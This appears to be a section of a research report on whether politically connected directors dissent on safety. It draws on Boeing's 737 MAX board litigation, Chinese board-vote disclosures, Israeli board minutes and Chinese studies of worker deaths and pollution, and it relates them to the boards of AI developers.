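| Susan Schwab | US trade representative | From 2010 |
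| Caroline Kennedy | Ambassador to Japan | From 2017 |
| Nikki Haley | Ambassador to the United Nations | 2019 to 2020 |
| John Richardson | Admiral, head of the US Navy | From 2019 |

The New York State Comptroller's *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2020) alleges that Boeing tended to reserve board seats for "well-connected political insiders" or chief executives with financial expertise, none of whom had experience relevant to building aircraft. Zurn repeated much of this in her account of the background, but her legal conclusions did not depend on it. The directors' careers alone cannot show why Boeing chose them. Resource dependence theory suggests that Boeing had reason to want directors with government connections, since it sells weapons to the Pentagon and needs the FAA's approval for its airliners.

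The complaint's description is also slightly unfair. Lawrence Kellner had run an airline, and Lynn Good ran an energy company with nuclear power stations. Neither had built aircraft, but both knew industries where an accident can kill many people.

According to the dates in the complaint, four of Boeing's thirteen directors at the time of the first crash were former officials. One of them, Duberstein, had been lead director for most of the aircraft's development. Research on politically connected chairs suggests that a director like him might discourage colleagues from objecting, but Zurn's account does not describe anyone deferring to him on safety. His pay may also have made him less likely to dissent. He received more than $5.3 million for his work as a director between 1997 and 2019, and higher pay had that effect on connected directors in Fu's Chinese data. Boeing's directors from business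 were also well paid.

### How they reacted to the crashes

After the Lion Air crash, Duberstein wrote to Muilenburg that the press was "terrible" and that Boeing should respond more aggressively to concerns about the 737 line and deliveries. After the second crash, Giambastiani sent Muilenburg an article and pointed him to a comment suggesting that the pilots were at fault. But directors from business reacted similarly. Edward Liddy, who had run an insurance company, praised Muilenburg's "strong leadership".

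Arthur Collins came closest to safety dissent. Five days after the second crash, he proposed that the board spend almost an entire meeting on quality. Collins had run Medtronic, a medical device maker, and recalled that its board meetings began with product safety, before finances. He was careful to add that the directors had not lost confidence in management. At its April meeting, the board spent about two and a quarter hours on the 737 MAX.

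Collins had no government career, but he had run a company whose products could kill people if they failed. Even so, Zurn does not describe him making such a proposal before 346 people had died, though he had been on Boeing's board since 2007.

Boeing's connections may have mattered more outside the boardroom. The funds alleged that its "well-connected leadership" had considerable influence over the FAA, which often let the company regulate itself. After the second crash, Muilenburg, as chief executive, spoke to President Trump and the transportation secretary, Elaine Chao, to try to keep the aircraft flying. Zurn does not report any former official on the board making similar calls. The FAA still grounded the aircraft within days.

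Outsiders may see fewer exchanges like these in future. Delaware changed its law in 2025 so that shareholders who inspect a company's records are generally limited to formal documents such as minutes and board papers, rather than emails like the one containing Collins's proposal.

### Giambastiani's committee and the new reporting lines

In April 2019 the board formed a temporary committee, chaired by Giambastiani, to review how Boeing designed and built aircraft. He was the only director present at more than half of its eighteen fact-finding sessions. In May he asked Boeing's chief engineer for information about pilot training and emergency checklists. This was the first time any board committee had formally requested information about the causes of the crashes. In June he proposed sending the Safety Review Board's reports to the audit committee and the full board.

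This is good evidence that a former official can help other people's objections reach the board. He was used to large organisations where subordinates have to report bad news to their superiors, and he did more of the committee's work than his colleagues. But he had already been a director for ten years when the board gave him the task, and it did so only after the FAA had grounded the aircraft, when any chair would have had strong reasons to demand answers.

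| Reporting line | Before the second crash | By the end of 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Board committee for aircraft safety | None | Permanent Aerospace Safety Committee, created in August |
| Employees' safety complaints | Went to middle managers | A new safety organisation could investigate them and pass them to the board |
| Yearly compliance report to the audit committee | Did not cover product safety | Included a safety category |
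| Reports to the chief executive | No regular reports from rank-and-file engineers' meetings | Weekly reports on safety issues raised there |

Under the settlement, which added to these changes, insurers would pay Boeing $237.5 million on the directors' behalf. *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, by the shareholders' lawyers Lieff Cabraser, describes a five-year ombudsperson programme to receive employees' safety concerns. Shepardson and Johnson reported for Reuters that Boeing would have to separate the jobs of chief executive and board chair. Fox Business' *Boeing shareholders reach settlement in 737 MAX board oversight suit* cited unnamed sources who did not expect the directors to admit wrongdoing. A judge approved the settlement in early 2022.

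The ombudsperson reports to Boeing's chief aerospace safety officer, an executive. Employees gained someone to approach outside their own chain of command, but they might still need an executive to take their concerns further.

### Standing and safety experience

Boeing also had a year to add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product-safety oversight, according to Carrier Management. High office alone would not meet this requirement. Government standing helps directors get a hearing, but they can judge the answers better if they have safety experience.

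Such experience could have helped the board question Boeing's own analysis of MCAS. Boeing's analysts found that a failure could be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond, but they assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds and so rated the danger as almost inconceivable. A former ambassador could have insisted on seeing this analysis, but someone who had managed dangerous machinery would be more likely to ask what the four-second assumption was based on and why the system depended on one sensor.

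John Richardson, who joined Boeing's board in October 2019, had experience in both government and safety. Before he became head of the US Navy, he ran its nuclear propulsion programme, which is responsible for the reactors on its submarines and aircraft carriers. That job involves training operators, examining small faults before they grow and stopping work when a reactor may be unsafe. It is far more relevant to aircraft safety than most senior government posts, although reactors differ from airliners and the Navy does not compete for customers.

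Giambastiani is harder to classify. The complaint mentions only his post with the Joint Chiefs, but he had also served on nuclear submarines. A short biography can omit a director's most relevant experience, so counting directors by their last government title is a poor way to measure a board's expertise.

The Seafarers Pension Plan's *Verified Class Action Complaint* (July 2020) listed twelve Boeing directors, including four former officials (Giambastiani, Kennedy, Richardson and Schwab). Former officials had made up almost the same share of the board at the time of the first crash, when far less safety information reached it. Their number therefore cannot explain the improvement, though Richardson's particular experience may have contributed.

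### The door plug

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew off a 737 MAX 9 at about 15,000 feet. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* reports eight minor injuries. Four bolts that should have held the panel in place were missing, according to American Machinist's *Shareholders Claim Boeing Misled on Safety* (2025).

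The National Transportation Safety Board completed its inquiry in June 2025. Factory workers had opened the panel to allow a repair, but nobody had made the required record of its removal, so no inspector knew to check the bolts afterwards. The investigators blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its factory workers, and also criticized the FAA's supervision.

An expert panel that Congress ordered after the crashes published its review in February 2024. It found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees on safety culture, and confusion about how to report concerns. Boeing had given more independence to the engineers who check its designs on the FAA's behalf, but the panel thought managers could still retaliate against them through pay and furlough decisions.

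Four years after Boeing created it, the new committee had therefore not fixed reporting on the factory floor. A removal that nobody recorded would not appear in any report to the directors. The accident does not show that the committee was useless, because it may have prevented failures that outsiders cannot count. The accident also came from a manufacturing error, the missing bolts, whereas MCAS was a design fault.

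Shareholders sued again, accusing the board of ignoring red flags and approving production targets that Boeing could not meet safely or lawfully, according to an account by Boeing's lawyers on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Zurn dismissed the case on 13 August 2026. She was by then a justice of the Delaware Supreme Court but decided the case as a trial judge (Skadden, 2026).

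The board now had a reporting system, which made bad faith much harder to allege. Wachtell Lipton (2026) points to the overhaul of safety oversight after the crashes, including the new committee. According to Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), a claim based on a red flag requires that the flag clearly signal illegality or imminent damage to the company, that directors consciously ignore it, and that it relate closely to the harm that follows. ch-aviation reports that Zurn found that much of the information that had reached the board was unrelated to the causes of the blowout.

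The two rulings give a worried director strong legal support for demanding a reporting system, because a board without one risks liability. They give much less support to a director who has received the reports and wants to slow production. Colleagues can reply that the warnings are general, that management is working on them and that the law requires only a good-faith effort.

### Nikki Haley's resignation

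Haley joined the board in spring 2019, after both crashes. She had been governor of South Carolina, where Boeing has a large factory, and then ambassador to the United Nations. She resigned in March 2020, when the pandemic had stopped most air travel and Boeing was asking for at least $60 billion in government support for the aerospace industry. In a letter that Boeing published, she objected to seeking a bailout that favoured the company over others and relied on taxpayers.

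Politically connected directors rarely dissent publicly in this way, but Haley's dissent was unrelated to safety. No Boeing director is known to have resigned in protest over the 737 MAX.

Haley had a good deal to gain in reputation (r in the earlier worked example) and little to lose. Opposing a bailout suited her politics, and she ran for president three years later. Her resignation would probably have been worthwhile to her even if it did not change the board's decision. Boeing later borrowed $25 billion from private investors and did not take the aid, but the investors' willingness to lend explains this better than her resignation does.

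She could also easily explain her objection in public because Boeing's request for aid was already known. A director who resigned over MCAS would have had to either reveal confidential engineering information or give a reason too vague to warn anyone.

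## Dissent on the record: Chinese board votes and Israeli board minutes

The emails of the Theranos and Boeing directors became public because both companies ended up in court. Such cases can't show how often directors object on an ordinary board, or whether those with government ties object more than their colleagues. China and Israel offer better evidence. Since 2004, Chinese listed companies have had to disclose dissenting votes by their independent directors, and eleven state-controlled Israeli companies let two researchers read their full board minutes. American companies publish nothing similar. None of these records concerns AI developers, and neither group of researchers lists safety as a main subject.

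### How China made dissent public

China's securities regulator wanted investors to learn of trouble early, so it made listed companies name any independent director who abstains or votes against a proposal, and publish the proposal's subject and the director's reasons.

Jiang, Wan and Zhao (2016), in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, collected these votes by hand from annual reports for 2004 to 2012. They counted abstentions as dissent, because a proposal needs a majority of yes votes and an abstention doesn't help it pass. They found 859 proposals, at 609 board meetings, on which at least one independent director dissented. The sample covers 285 companies and 1,126 independent directors, including those who voted yes.

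Only about 6 per cent of independent directors dissented at least once in those nine years, and Jiang and colleagues estimate that dissent occurred at 0.6 per cent of board meetings. On most of the disputed proposals, a single director objected. The most common subjects were investments, mergers and restructuring (30 per cent), deals with related parties such as a large shareholder's other companies (16 per cent), accounting and disclosure (14 per cent), and appointments (14 per cent).

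### Comparing directors who voted on the same proposal

Simply counting who dissents would be misleading, because companies choose both their directors and the proposals those directors vote on. Executives who face tough directors may bring fewer bad proposals, so those directors could dissent less often than timid ones at other companies. Jiang and colleagues avoided much of this problem by comparing directors who voted on the same proposal. These directors faced the same company, year and question, so any difference in their votes had to come from the directors themselves. The comparison uses 721 proposals on which independent directors split, and 34 per cent of the votes on them were dissents.

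The results are odds ratios, which compare the odds in one group with the odds in a comparison group. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A ratio of 0.5 means half the odds of the comparison group, and a ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Director | Compared with | Ratio of the odds of dissent |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years older | A colleague ten years younger | 0.88 |
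| In a first term | A colleague in a second term | 0.79 |
| Has a social tie to the chair, chief executive or owner | A colleague without one | 0.70 |
| Chair or chief executive of another company | Directors from miscellaneous professions | 0.34 |
| Government official | The same group | 0.53 |
| Academic | The same group | 1.02 |
| Lawyer | The same group | 1.85 |
| Accountant | The same group | 2.29 |

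Younger directors dissented more, probably because they have longer careers ahead in which a reputation for diligence can help them. Age mattered mainly for directors who already had a reputation, measured by press coverage or seats on several boards. It made no difference among directors with only one seat.

Better-known directors also dissented more in general. Jiang and colleagues considered that a director with a good reputation might object more in order to protect it, or might exploit it by doing favours for management. The votes fit the first explanation better. This suggests that famous former officials would be relatively willing to dissent, although George Shultz and James Mattis defended Theranos despite having more reputation to protect than almost anyone in the Chinese sample.

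Chinese independent directors may serve only two three-year terms at a company. First-term directors, who could still be reappointed, were about five percentage points less likely to dissent than colleagues who could not. They had reason to be cautious, since 45 per cent of dissenters were reappointed, compared with 56 per cent of those who did not dissent.

### Opposite results for directors from government

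Jiang and colleagues included directors' professions only as background variables, but they found that officials had about half the odds of dissenting that directors from miscellaneous professions had. They define officials in one place as people who work in government and in another as former officials, so the category may include both.

Fu tested political connections directly and found the opposite. In Fu's data, connected independent directors had about twice the odds of dissenting as unconnected colleagues on the same proposal (odds ratio 2.04). The thesis covers 392 disputed proposals at 205 companies from 2004 to 2014. Fu counted directors as connected if they had ever worked in central or local government or belonged to a people's congress or the political consultative conference, an advisory body.

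**Illustration: one director, two estimates**

Suppose a director without a government tie has a one-in-three chance of dissenting on a disputed proposal (odds of 0.5). For a director with a tie, Fu's odds ratio would give odds of about 1.02, or roughly a one-in-two chance, while the ratio from Jiang and colleagues would give odds of about 0.26, or roughly one in five.

The findings may differ partly because the researchers classified directors differently. Jiang and colleagues gave each director one main profession, so they would normally count an accountant who had once worked in a ministry as an accountant, while Fu would count the same person as politically connected. Accountants and lawyers dissented most in the larger study, and Fu's comparison does not adjust for either profession. Some of the boldness that Fu attributes to political power could therefore come from professional skill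 or fear of legal liability.

The researchers also used different records. Fu started from a database of 30,352 opinions issued by independent directors, while Jiang and colleagues read the votes in annual reports. In a 2014 draft, Jiang and colleagues noted that 65 per cent of the events with a dissenting vote had no accompanying public opinion on record. The two studies could therefore cover largely different disputes in the same country.

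The larger study is somewhat better evidence on whether officials object more than their colleagues, because it covers more than twice as many proposals and adjusts for profession, but it was not designed to answer that question. Neither study can show what the same person would have done without a government career.

Officials had lower odds of dissenting than directors from most other professions, but about 1.6 times the odds of people who chaired or ran other companies. Executives from other companies made up about half of independent directors in the United States at the time, but only 14 per cent in the Chinese sample. A former official who joins an American board may therefore sit among colleagues who are even less inclined to object. OpenAI's board, for example, includes two serving bank chief executives. Jiang and colleagues did not test the gap between officials and chief executives,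 so it is suggestive at best.

### Ties to people still in power

In Fu's data, the link between connections and dissent came from directors with experience in government administration. Membership of a legislative or advisory body made no clear difference. Ties to central government roughly doubled the odds of dissent. The estimate for local government was smaller, but too imprecise to show that local ties had any effect or that they mattered less than central ones.

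The contrast was sharper when Fu split directors at age 65, a substitute for retirement from government, which Fu could not identify. Fu's figures imply that below that age, directors with administrative ties had about 2.8 times the odds of dissenting that colleagues without them had, but only about a quarter of the odds above it. Fu's explanation is that directors near the end of a political career have less power to draw on and less reason to please the government.

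This finding calls for caution because only about a tenth of the directors were over 65, so the estimate depends on few votes. The cut-off may also be wrong for many directors, because Jiang and colleagues give 60 as the compulsory retirement age for state-sector employees. If the pattern is real, it gives less reason to expect boldness from retired officials such as Paul Nakasone and Chris Liddell. Paul Christiano still works for the US government, but he has recused himself from the agency work that would give him leverage over OpenAI.

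Connected directors also tended to object more mildly, though the statistical evidence for this is weak. Among directors who dissented, connected directors had a little over half the odds that others did of choosing a strong form, such as outright disagreement, instead of an abstention or a qualified opinion. Fu suggests that connected directors were trying to satisfy the state without angering the company's controlling shareholder. At an AI developer, a similar compromise might be to ask for extra safeguards without opposing the release.

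In Fu's data, having worked for a foreign company had a stronger influence on dissent than a government career. Directors with foreign-company experience had about six times the odds of dissenting, but they made up only about 5 per cent of the sample, so the exact figure is uncertain.

### The debt to the chair

In *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards*, Ma and Khanna argue that directors owe the chair who appointed them for the seat's pay and status, and return the favour with support. This obligation weakens when the chair leaves, which would explain why dissent then rises.

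Directors also dissented more in the 60 days before they or the chair left. Ma and Khanna compare this period to the last round of a game. A director and chair who expect to keep working together can return favours or punish slights at the next meeting, but once one of them is about to leave, the director has little goodwill to lose.

Another possible explanation is that a chair leaves because the company is in trouble, which also gives directors more to object to. Ma and Khanna found more dissent where performance was poor. The Communist Party regularly moves chairs between the boards of state-owned companies, so some departures there have little to do with trouble. But a director may meet the same chair again on another board, and so has less reason to treat the relationship as over.

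The other Chinese studies support the idea that personal ties restrain dissent, although researchers disagree about political ties. Fu found that directors who had joined under the current chair had about half the odds of dissenting. Jiang and colleagues counted as social ties a shared employer, military unit or home province, or graduation from the same university within three years of each other. The studies' samples overlap, so their findings are not fully independent.

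A chair's political position seems to restrain dissent too. In votes from 2004 to 2016, Chen and colleagues found that this "social hierarchy effect" was weaker in state-owned companies and stronger in those with a strong Confucian influence, where respect for rank probably matters more. An American AI developer is privately owned, which suggests a stronger effect, but its directors are probably less deferential to rank, which suggests a weaker one.

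### What dissent did to directors' careers

About 10.7 per cent of dissenters left the board before their term ended, compared with 7.1 per cent of other independent directors. Jiang and colleagues found that dissent roughly doubled the odds of an early exit when they compared directors on the same board. The increase was clear for less well-known directors but not significant for those with press coverage or several board seats.

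Dissenters gained an average of 0.15 more seats at other companies over the next three years than colleagues who had voted yes. Again, the difference came from directors who were not yet well known, since companies looking for a diligent director learned something new about them. A former minister or general is more like the established directors, who neither lost nor gained much by dissenting, so being well known may make objecting less risky for them but also removes the career reward.

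Ma and Khanna's finding that dissenters tended to leave the market for directors altogether is harder to reconcile with these figures. Jiang and colleagues found that dissenters lost an average of 0.40 seats on other boards, almost the same as the 0.42 their colleagues lost, so other companies did not seem to be shutting them out.

Fu also found that dissenters were less likely to win reappointment but more likely to gain new seats. The state rewarded politically connected directors for dissent, but a government that saw a safety objection as an obstacle would have no reason to do the same.

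Dissent seems to have given directors some protection from regulators. At companies that broke the rules, 44 per cent of independent directors received a penalty. Jiang and colleagues estimate that dissenting reduced this chance to about 31 per cent, although the result is not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. A second test, which also accounted for the severity of the penalty, was significant at that level. Directors whose colleagues dissented had similar estimated protection, but this estimate is less certain. A director who shares a colleague's doubts may therefore benefit without speaking up, which may be one reason so many dissenters dissented alone.

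### Why a losing vote still mattered

Companies adopted 92 per cent of the disputed proposals, but the votes still had consequences because outsiders heard about them. According to Jiang and colleagues, news coverage of the company and the disputed issue rose to more than eight times its normal level on the day of disclosure. Over the 21 days around the announcement, the companies' shares returned on average about 2.0 to 2.6 percentage points less than market movements would predict. The shortfall was larger where professional investors owned little of the company, probably because small investors had fewer other sources of information.

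Regulators also reacted to dissent. In June 2004, three independent directors of Ha Ci voted against deals proposed by its controlling shareholders. The securities regulator immediately opened an investigation, citing the dissent, and penalised both the company and its chair. Jiang and colleagues report that dissent almost always led to an investigation. They concede that some directors may also dissent when they already expect the regulator to take an interest.

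Dissent in China had much of its effect through disclosure. A director who loses a vote at OpenAI or Anthropic cannot count on that disclosure. Anthropic's listing does not change this, because the American disclosure rule covers resignations in protest but not lost votes.

### Inside eleven Israeli companies

Minutes record much more than votes. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2013), in *What do boards really do?*, studied the minutes of 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings at eleven Israeli companies in which the state held a large stake. The minutes ran to nearly 4,800 pages and covered one year per company between 2007 and 2009. They classified 2,459 items, of which 1,422 were decisions and the rest updates.

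| What the boards did | How often |
|---|---|
| Disagreed with the chief executive, wholly or in part, when voting | 2.5 per cent of cases |
| Failed to vote unanimously | 3.3 per cent of cases |
| Asked for more information or a later update | 8 per cent of items |
| Took an initiative, such as changing a proposal | 8.1 per cent of items |
| Considered more than one option | About 1 per cent of items |
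| Asked for information, took an initiative or voted against the chief executive at least once | 63 per cent of meetings |

The abstract of the 2011 draft puts disagreement with the chief executive at 3.3 per cent, but the draft's text and the published article put it at 2.5 per cent. If the percentages apply to the overall totals, the boards voted against the chief executive about 35 times and asked for more information about 200 times, so a researcher who saw only the votes would have missed most of their activity.

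The boards saw only one option for almost every item. A safety committee in that position would see a plan to release a model with certain safeguards, but its members would have to suggest delaying the release or limiting it to fewer customers themselves. In the Israeli minutes, approving a proposal with small changes counted as an initiative, so a board could change a proposal and still vote for it unanimously.

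Four chief executives left during the period, and Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach found from the minutes that boards had clearly forced out at least two of them, though public information gave no sign of this. Boards that almost always vote with a chief executive may still be willing to dismiss one, and executives who know this have a reason to bring proposals that the directors will accept.

### What state control does to the comparison

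Government ministers, usually the finance minister and one other, appointed the directors of these companies, so almost all of them were state appointees in the terms used for AI boards. Directors needed some connection to the ministers, but the rules largely kept politicians out. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach therefore had no comparison group of directors without a government tie, and the low rate of opposition can't show whether the tie made directors less willing to dissent.

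The directors had little personal reason to be timid. They earned only $185 to $350 a meeting, and the government did not base their reappointment on their own performance or the company's. The law required them to run the company commercially, as private directors would. Nine of the eleven companies were wholly state-owned, so the directors usually had no private shareholders to please.

Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach think their findings probably apply to other companies, because the boards they studied behaved much like those in interview studies of American listed companies. That is reasonable for routine business but less convincing for a dispute in which the government wants a particular outcome, since the minister who appointed the directors could then have an interest in the vote.

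Chinese boards seem to have recorded dissent much less often than Israeli ones. A Chinese survey found that boards considered an average of 3.6 proposals a meeting. If that was typical, independent directors dissented on roughly 0.2 per cent of proposals, while 3.3 per cent of Israeli votes were not unanimous. The Israeli figure covers all directors, not just independent ones, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Publicity may explain part of it, because Israeli directors disagreed in confidential minutes, whereas public dissent in China could lower the share price and get the regulator involved.

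### What votes and minutes leave out

Ma and Khanna describe disclosed dissent in China as a lower bound on actual disagreement, because boards try to settle objections before a vote. A chair can withdraw a proposal or change it until the objector is satisfied, and the published record then contains no dissent.

| What a worried director does | Chinese voting record | Full minutes |
|---|---|---|
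| Calls the chair before the meeting, who withdraws the proposal | Nothing | Nothing, unless someone mentions the call |
| Asks for another test, then votes yes | Nothing | A request for information |
| Abstains alone | A dissent, with the director's name and reasons | The abstention and the discussion |
| Persuades all the other independent directors to vote no | A dissent by each of them | The votes and the discussion |

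Comparing directors' votes on the same proposal works only if some of them voted yes, so this method leaves out every proposal that all the independent directors opposed. Jiang and colleagues had to drop 119 proposals for this reason, and Fu dropped 96 out of 392. Dissent was most successful within the group on these proposals. If former officials are unusually good at persuading colleagues, the method will exclude the votes where they were most persuasive.

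Jiang and colleagues suggest that executives also hold back doubtful proposals when they expect directors to object. When the researchers added similar companies with no recorded dissent to their sample, directors in their second term no longer dissented more than those in their first. The gap between officials and other directors also disappeared. This may be because executives bring weaker proposals to boards they expect to be lenient, which gives even a mild official more to object to, but the data cannot confirm it.

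Minutes record requests that votes miss, but they cover only what people say in the meeting. The chief executive attended virtually every meeting in the Israeli study, so directors who wanted to discuss the chief executive frankly might have done so elsewhere. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach also found that larger boards were less often unanimous and less likely to accept the chief executive's proposals. They think larger groups may be harder to win over before the meeting, which suggests that such persuasion does take place.

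Zico Kolter's testimony about OpenAI's safety committee fits this pattern. A list of the committee's votes might omit its two formal requests for delay and the questions that held up other models. It would also omit employee warnings that never reached a director.

### What carries over to American AI boards

The Chinese directors were mostly protecting small shareholders' money. A director can often judge a loan guarantee or a deal with a related company by reading the documents, and the securities regulator supports anyone who objects to a bad one. But understanding a dangerous AI model may take weeks of testing, and the government may be the customer asking for the model.

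Independent directors also have more power on the SSC than on a Chinese board. They were usually a minority on the Chinese boards, whereas all the SSC's known members are independent and can hold back a release if enough of them agree. Chinese data on lone dissenters are therefore a poor guide to a small committee where one more vote might decide the outcome.

Pay could restrain American directors more than Chinese ones. The average Chinese independent director in the sample earned about $6,840 a year. Jiang and colleagues calculate that, relative to average national income per person, this was about half of what directors of large and medium-sized American companies received. If higher pay discourages dissent in the United States the way it seemed to in Fu's data, a former official's board fees may affect dissent as much as the official's career does.

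The findings about directors' sense of obligation to the people who gave them their seats probably carry over best, because they depend less on Chinese law or on what a government wants. Directors in China objected least while the chair who was in place when they joined still held the post. At OpenAI, Bret Taylor was already chair when Nakasone joined the board, and he still was in June 2026. At Anthropic, the trust elected Liddell in February 2026. Two of the trust's four current members joined after that, so they had no part in electing him but can decide whether he keeps his seat.

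## Whether politically connected companies are safer or better policed

Board votes and minutes show how often directors object, but not whether those objections make the company's workers, neighbours or customers safer. To find that out, researchers look at outcomes such as deaths, pollution, penalties and fraud. Penalties are easy to misread, because a company that inspectors rarely punish may be careful or may have political connections that keep inspectors away. Deaths are a better measure because they are harder to hide.

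Nobody has comparable data on AI developers. Most of the evidence comes from Chinese listed companies, and the study that measures deaths concerns executives, not independent directors.

### Worker deaths in China's hazardous industries

Fisman and Wang (2015), in *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, studied listed Chinese companies in nine dangerous industries, including coal mining, chemicals and construction, from 2008 to 2013. Their data cover 1,475 company-years, in which 1,332 workers died. They counted a company as connected if its chair, vice-chair, chief executive or a deputy chief executive had been mayor or vice-mayor of the company's city, or an official of at least the same rank. Over 90 per cent of these executives came from city government. Local safety boards do most safety enforcement in China and may not be independent of local officials.

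Connected companies averaged 0.084 deaths a year per 1,000 employees, compared with 0.024 at other companies. For a company with 10,000 employees, that is about eight deaths in a decade instead of two. Connected companies were also larger and more often state-owned, so the raw figures are not a fair comparison. After adjusting for such differences, Fisman and Wang estimated that the death rate at connected companies was two to three times the rate elsewhere. Their May 2013 draft put it at five times, so the size of the gap is less certain than its existence.

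They also compared the same companies in different years, as connected executives arrived and left. A company's death rate was about 0.05 per 1,000 employees higher in years that began with a connected executive. This comparison accounts for lasting differences between companies, such as a mine's geology, but not for changes that coincide with an appointment. For example, a company might hire a former mayor because it needs permits for a risky new project.

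Fisman and Wang considered whether companies hire connected executives to handle accidents they already expect. If so, a connected company's shares should fall less than other companies' after a death, but they fell more. This finding addresses the suspicion about crisis management better than the one about permits. Fisman and Wang warn against reading their results as proof of causation.

### Fewer inspections until somebody dies

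Fisman and Wang argue that connected executives can keep regulators away, which lets the company save money on safety. They looked for press reports of major safety violations and for pollution fines at companies that had a connected executive in only some years.

| Share of company-years with | Connected executive | No connected executive |
|---|---|---|
| A reported safety violation, when no worker had died | 0 per cent | 4.6 per cent |
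| A reported safety violation, when a worker had died | 16 per cent | 15.8 per cent |
| A pollution fine | 7.1 per cent | 17 per cent |

The zero is striking but is based on few cases. If connections made no difference, a gap that large would still appear by chance about 11 per cent of the time. Press reports also leave out any inspections that newspapers didn't cover.

The protection seems to have ended when a worker died. Over the next 30 trading days, connected companies' shares fell by more than 8 percentage points relative to those of other companies, and their higher profitability disappeared the following year. A connected company had a 64 per cent chance of still having a connected executive a year later if no worker had died, and a 45 per cent chance if one had. The executives themselves lost little, since they found senior posts at other companies in 19 of the 26 cases in which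 a company lost its connection after a death.

These findings matter for safety dissent because an employee's warning is harder to dismiss when managers expect an inspector to find the same fault. An executive who can keep the inspector away removes that pressure without silencing anyone. This is an inference, since Fisman and Wang had no data on employees' complaints.

Political connections raised death rates much less where officials had a personal reason to prevent accidents. In 2005, Chinese provinces began adopting "no safety, no promotion" rules, which made local officials' careers depend on meeting safety targets. NBER's *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections in China* (2015), a digest of the research, reports that 20 of 31 provinces had such rules by 2014. Death rates then fell by 86 per cent at connected companies and 30 per cent at others, which almost closed the gap. The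 provinces chose when to adopt the rules, and deaths were falling anyway, so Fisman and Wang treat this evidence as suggestive. They also found that connected companies received fewer pollution fines after the rules took effect, perhaps because they had started using their influence on environmental regulators instead.

Dan Driscoll at OpenAI and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, now an executive at Anthropic, resemble the people in this study more than Paul Nakasone or Chris Liddell do. But neither Driscoll nor Cuéllar came from an agency that inspects AI developers, and the United States has no AI licensing inspectorate whose inspections a well-connected executive could block. An AI company's connections could instead influence whether the government creates one, or how officials respond to a worrying result from a voluntary test.

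### The rule that removed officials from boards

Companies choose their own directors, so differences between companies with and without politically connected boards may reflect why they chose those directors. Researchers get a better test when someone outside the company removes the directors. The Chinese Communist Party did this on 19 October 2013, when its Organization Department barred serving officials from holding posts in companies. The rule was part of an anti-corruption campaign and also covered people who had left office within the previous three years.

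The rule had some gaps. *Politically connected boards, value or cost*, a study of how investors reacted, notes that officials could apply for an exception and that the ban on recent retirees applied to local companies. According to Wang's *Political Connections, Environmental Violations and Punishment*, the ban covered retirees only at companies in fields they had once supervised. Officials did not have to leave at once, and resignations continued for more than two years. Even so, the share of heavily polluting companies in Wang's sample with an official or recent official as an independent director fell from more than 60 per cent before the rule to about 25 per cent in 2015.

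An equivalent American rule would bar Paul Christiano from OpenAI's board while he works for the Commerce Department. On the strictest reading, it would have kept Nakasone off the board until early 2027, three years after he left the National Security Agency. It would not affect Liddell, who joined Anthropic's board five years after leaving the White House.

### Environmental spending depends on who owns the company

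The rule helped researchers study how connected directors affect spending on pollution control. *Political Connection and Environmental Protection Investment* (Qi, Niu and He, 2023) found that state-owned companies with at least one politically connected director spent on average about 57 per cent more on environmental protection, relative to their size, than those with none. Private companies with such a director spent about 46 per cent less than other private companies.

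*Political Connection and Environmental Protection Investment* analyzes 903 company-years at state-owned companies and 630 at private ones. After the 2013 rule, environmental spending fell at the affected state-owned companies and rose at the affected private ones, compared with companies the rule did not affect. The direction of both results held when the researchers adjusted for the companies' finances, ownership and industry. This is better evidence of cause than a simple comparison of boards, though companies that had appointed officials may have differed in other ways.

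Qi and colleagues think the directors do different jobs in state-owned and private companies. In a state-owned company, the government appoints them and they act as its supervisors, so they have reason to support spending that helps officials meet environmental targets. A private company hires them for their contacts, which can help it avoid regulation and the expense of complying. In private companies, spending was even lower when the connected director had held a higher rank.

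OpenAI and Anthropic are privately owned, so this study gives some reason for pessimism about the former government officials on their boards. It may be consistent with Zhu and Yoshikawa's more hopeful finding about officials on the boards of privately owned companies, because a director who is careful with shareholders' money may also oppose spending it on cleaner equipment.

The pattern for state-owned companies came mainly from directors who also took part in daily operations, so it is weaker evidence about independent directors, who attend meetings and read papers. Spending is also an imperfect measure of environmental protection, because a dirtier factory may need more expensive equipment.

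### More punishment after officials left

Wang studied 816 records of environmental punishment at 386 heavily polluting companies between 2012 and 2015. Wang matched companies that lost official directors because of the rule with similar companies that did not, then compared how the two groups' penalties changed. This difference-in-differences method removes trends that affect both groups, such as a national campaign against smog.

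After companies lost officials from their boards, authorities punished them more often and more severely, relative to the comparison group. The effect was stronger at private companies, in regions with inefficient courts and in regions with more corruption. Losing directors who had worked for universities, state companies or other publicly funded bodies made no difference. This supports the view that the officials' connections mattered, not just the disruption of replacing a director.

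The result has two possible explanations. The officials may have protected the companies from punishment, or they may have helped them obey the law, so that violations rose when they left. Qi and colleagues' results make protection the more likely explanation for private companies, since those companies spent more on pollution control after losing their officials, but the two studies used different samples. Another study of China's most polluting listed companies found that connected ones were less likely to pollute, so whether connections make companies cleaner remains unsettled.

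If an AI developer's penalties fell similarly after a former official joined its board, the reason would be hard to determine. Regulators might be treating the company more leniently, or the new director might have persuaded it to fix problems sooner. Test results from an outside evaluator would help show which explanation was right, provided the evaluator did not depend on the same officials.

### How to calculate an abnormal return

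Several researchers have used share prices to judge what the 2013 rule did to companies. An abnormal return is a share's return in excess of what market movements would predict. To calculate it, researchers first measure how strongly the share usually moves with the market, a number called beta. A share with a beta of 1.2 tends to rise by 1.2 per cent when the market rises by 1 per cent. For each day around the news,

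abnormal return = actual return − (beta × market return)

The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the daily abnormal returns. Zhang (2019), in *Value of Politically Connected Independent Directors*, estimated each company's beta from trading between 280 and 90 days before the rule, so that news of the rule could not affect the estimate.

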